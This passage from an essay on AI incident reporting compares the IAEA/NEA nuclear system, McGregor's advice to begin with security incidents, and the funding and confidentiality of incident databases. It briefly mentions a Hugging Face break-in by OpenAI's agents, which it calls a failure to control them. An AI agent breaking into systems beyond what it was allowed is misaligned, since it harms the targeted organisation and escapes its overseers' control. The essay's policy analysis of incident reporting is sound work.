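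The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency jointly run a reporting system for nuclear power plants. According to Wei and Heim, a country must generally have a national reporting system before it applies to join. IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations* explains that each country appoints authorised users, who submit its reports and pass on lessons from elsewhere. Thirty-seven countries took part in 2022. The OECD recommends that member countries require their authorities to exchange information through the system, but allows them to do so under their own rules.

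The countries submitted 246 reports between 2015 and 2017, according to PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience from the IAEA/NEA international reporting system*. That is about two per country per year, so national authorities presumably select the most instructive cases. A published overview groups the lessons from all three years under human performance, equipment, and management and oversight. This helps engineers find patterns, but a hospital needs to be told about a decimal fault the same day.

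The nuclear rule is sensible, because an international body can hardly pick out the important cases if nobody has collected the rest. But applied to AI, it would exclude countries without a national system, which may be where outsiders know least about AI harms. Independent databases can cover these countries. The AI Incident Database's editor could record deepfakes in Kosovo from the local press without waiting for the country's government to set up a reporting system.

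### Should governments start with security incidents?

McGregor wanted companies and governments to form a federation for sharing incidents, which is why he called his organisation the Responsible AI Collaborative. By June 2026 the federation had not formed in the way he had hoped.

He advises governments to begin with security incidents, in which someone exploits a weakness in an AI system, because reporting them is already routine and less contentious. He also asks them to label the data explicitly as AI security incidents, which he says avoids many conflicts between security specialists and people who work on other kinds of safety. Once a government has built staff and experience, it could extend the system to other harms.

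This advice is politically realistic, but the resulting system would miss the dropped "not", the shop's biased face recognition and the decimal fault. People would also have to classify an incident before they understood it. A hospital that sees several wrong doses may not know whether an intruder tampered with the assistant or the model made mistakes.

The Hugging Face break-in would also be hard to classify, because it was both a security incident for Hugging Face and a failure by OpenAI to control its own agents. A form for security incidents might record how the agents got in but not why they tried.

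The habits of security work could also be hard to change later. Security specialists often keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, but users need to hear about a safety hazard quickly. Wei and Heim note that reporting systems historically began with safety and were later adapted for security, the opposite of McGregor's order. He may still be right, since those systems developed in industries that regulators already supervised, and software has no comparable tradition.

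In an April 2026 paper, Abraham and colleagues, including McGregor, favour extending the European Union's duty to report serious incidents to all types of incident, with clear triggers such as "any unwanted harm to legal rights". This is broader than McGregor's later advice, but the two are compatible if the paper describes a good system and the advice describes the easiest way to start building one.

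A government could follow his advice on mandatory reporting and still accept voluntary reports of any harm from the first day. It would need staff to read them, but it would learn which other harms were common enough to justify a legal duty to report. If it accepted only reports of security incidents, independent databases would have to cover almost everything else.

### Public money and secrecy

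Abraham and colleagues also propose that governments support independent databases to check reports from industry and cover neglected areas, such as AI in farming and legal aid. McGregor's organisation would be an obvious candidate for this money, but the proposal makes sense regardless. Croxton and colleagues' lower estimate for a national hub was $10 million a year, and 3% of that, or $300,000, could pay for a few editors.

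Public funding could weaken the independence that makes such a check worthwhile. If a database showed that a ministry's AI system had wrongly stopped people's benefits, the ministry might not renew the database's grant. Editors who expected this might choose milder wording without being asked. Multi-year grants, several sources of funding and a rule that funders have no say over individual entries would help. The AI Incident Database lets anyone download a complete copy, so another group could carry on the work if its funding ended.

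Access to confidential information creates a different kind of dependence. An agency might show editors its confidential reports if they signed a non-disclosure agreement. The editors' entries would become more accurate, but if a journalist later uncovered the same facts, they might hesitate to publish them in case the agency accused them of a leak. The agency could also threaten to end their access after a critical article. It would be better for the editors to work only from public information, and for a separate team or auditor to see the confidential files and publish the results of the matching.

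Officials might also use confidentiality to avoid embarrassment. The Stanford programme faced a similar problem when some people objected that opponents of dams could read its records. It replied that the benefits to engineers and the public far outweighed any disadvantage, and that anyone could already buy books about dam failures. For AI, a law could require the agency to publish an anonymised record within, say, two years of closing a case, unless it gave an outside reviewer a specific reason for keeping the record secret.
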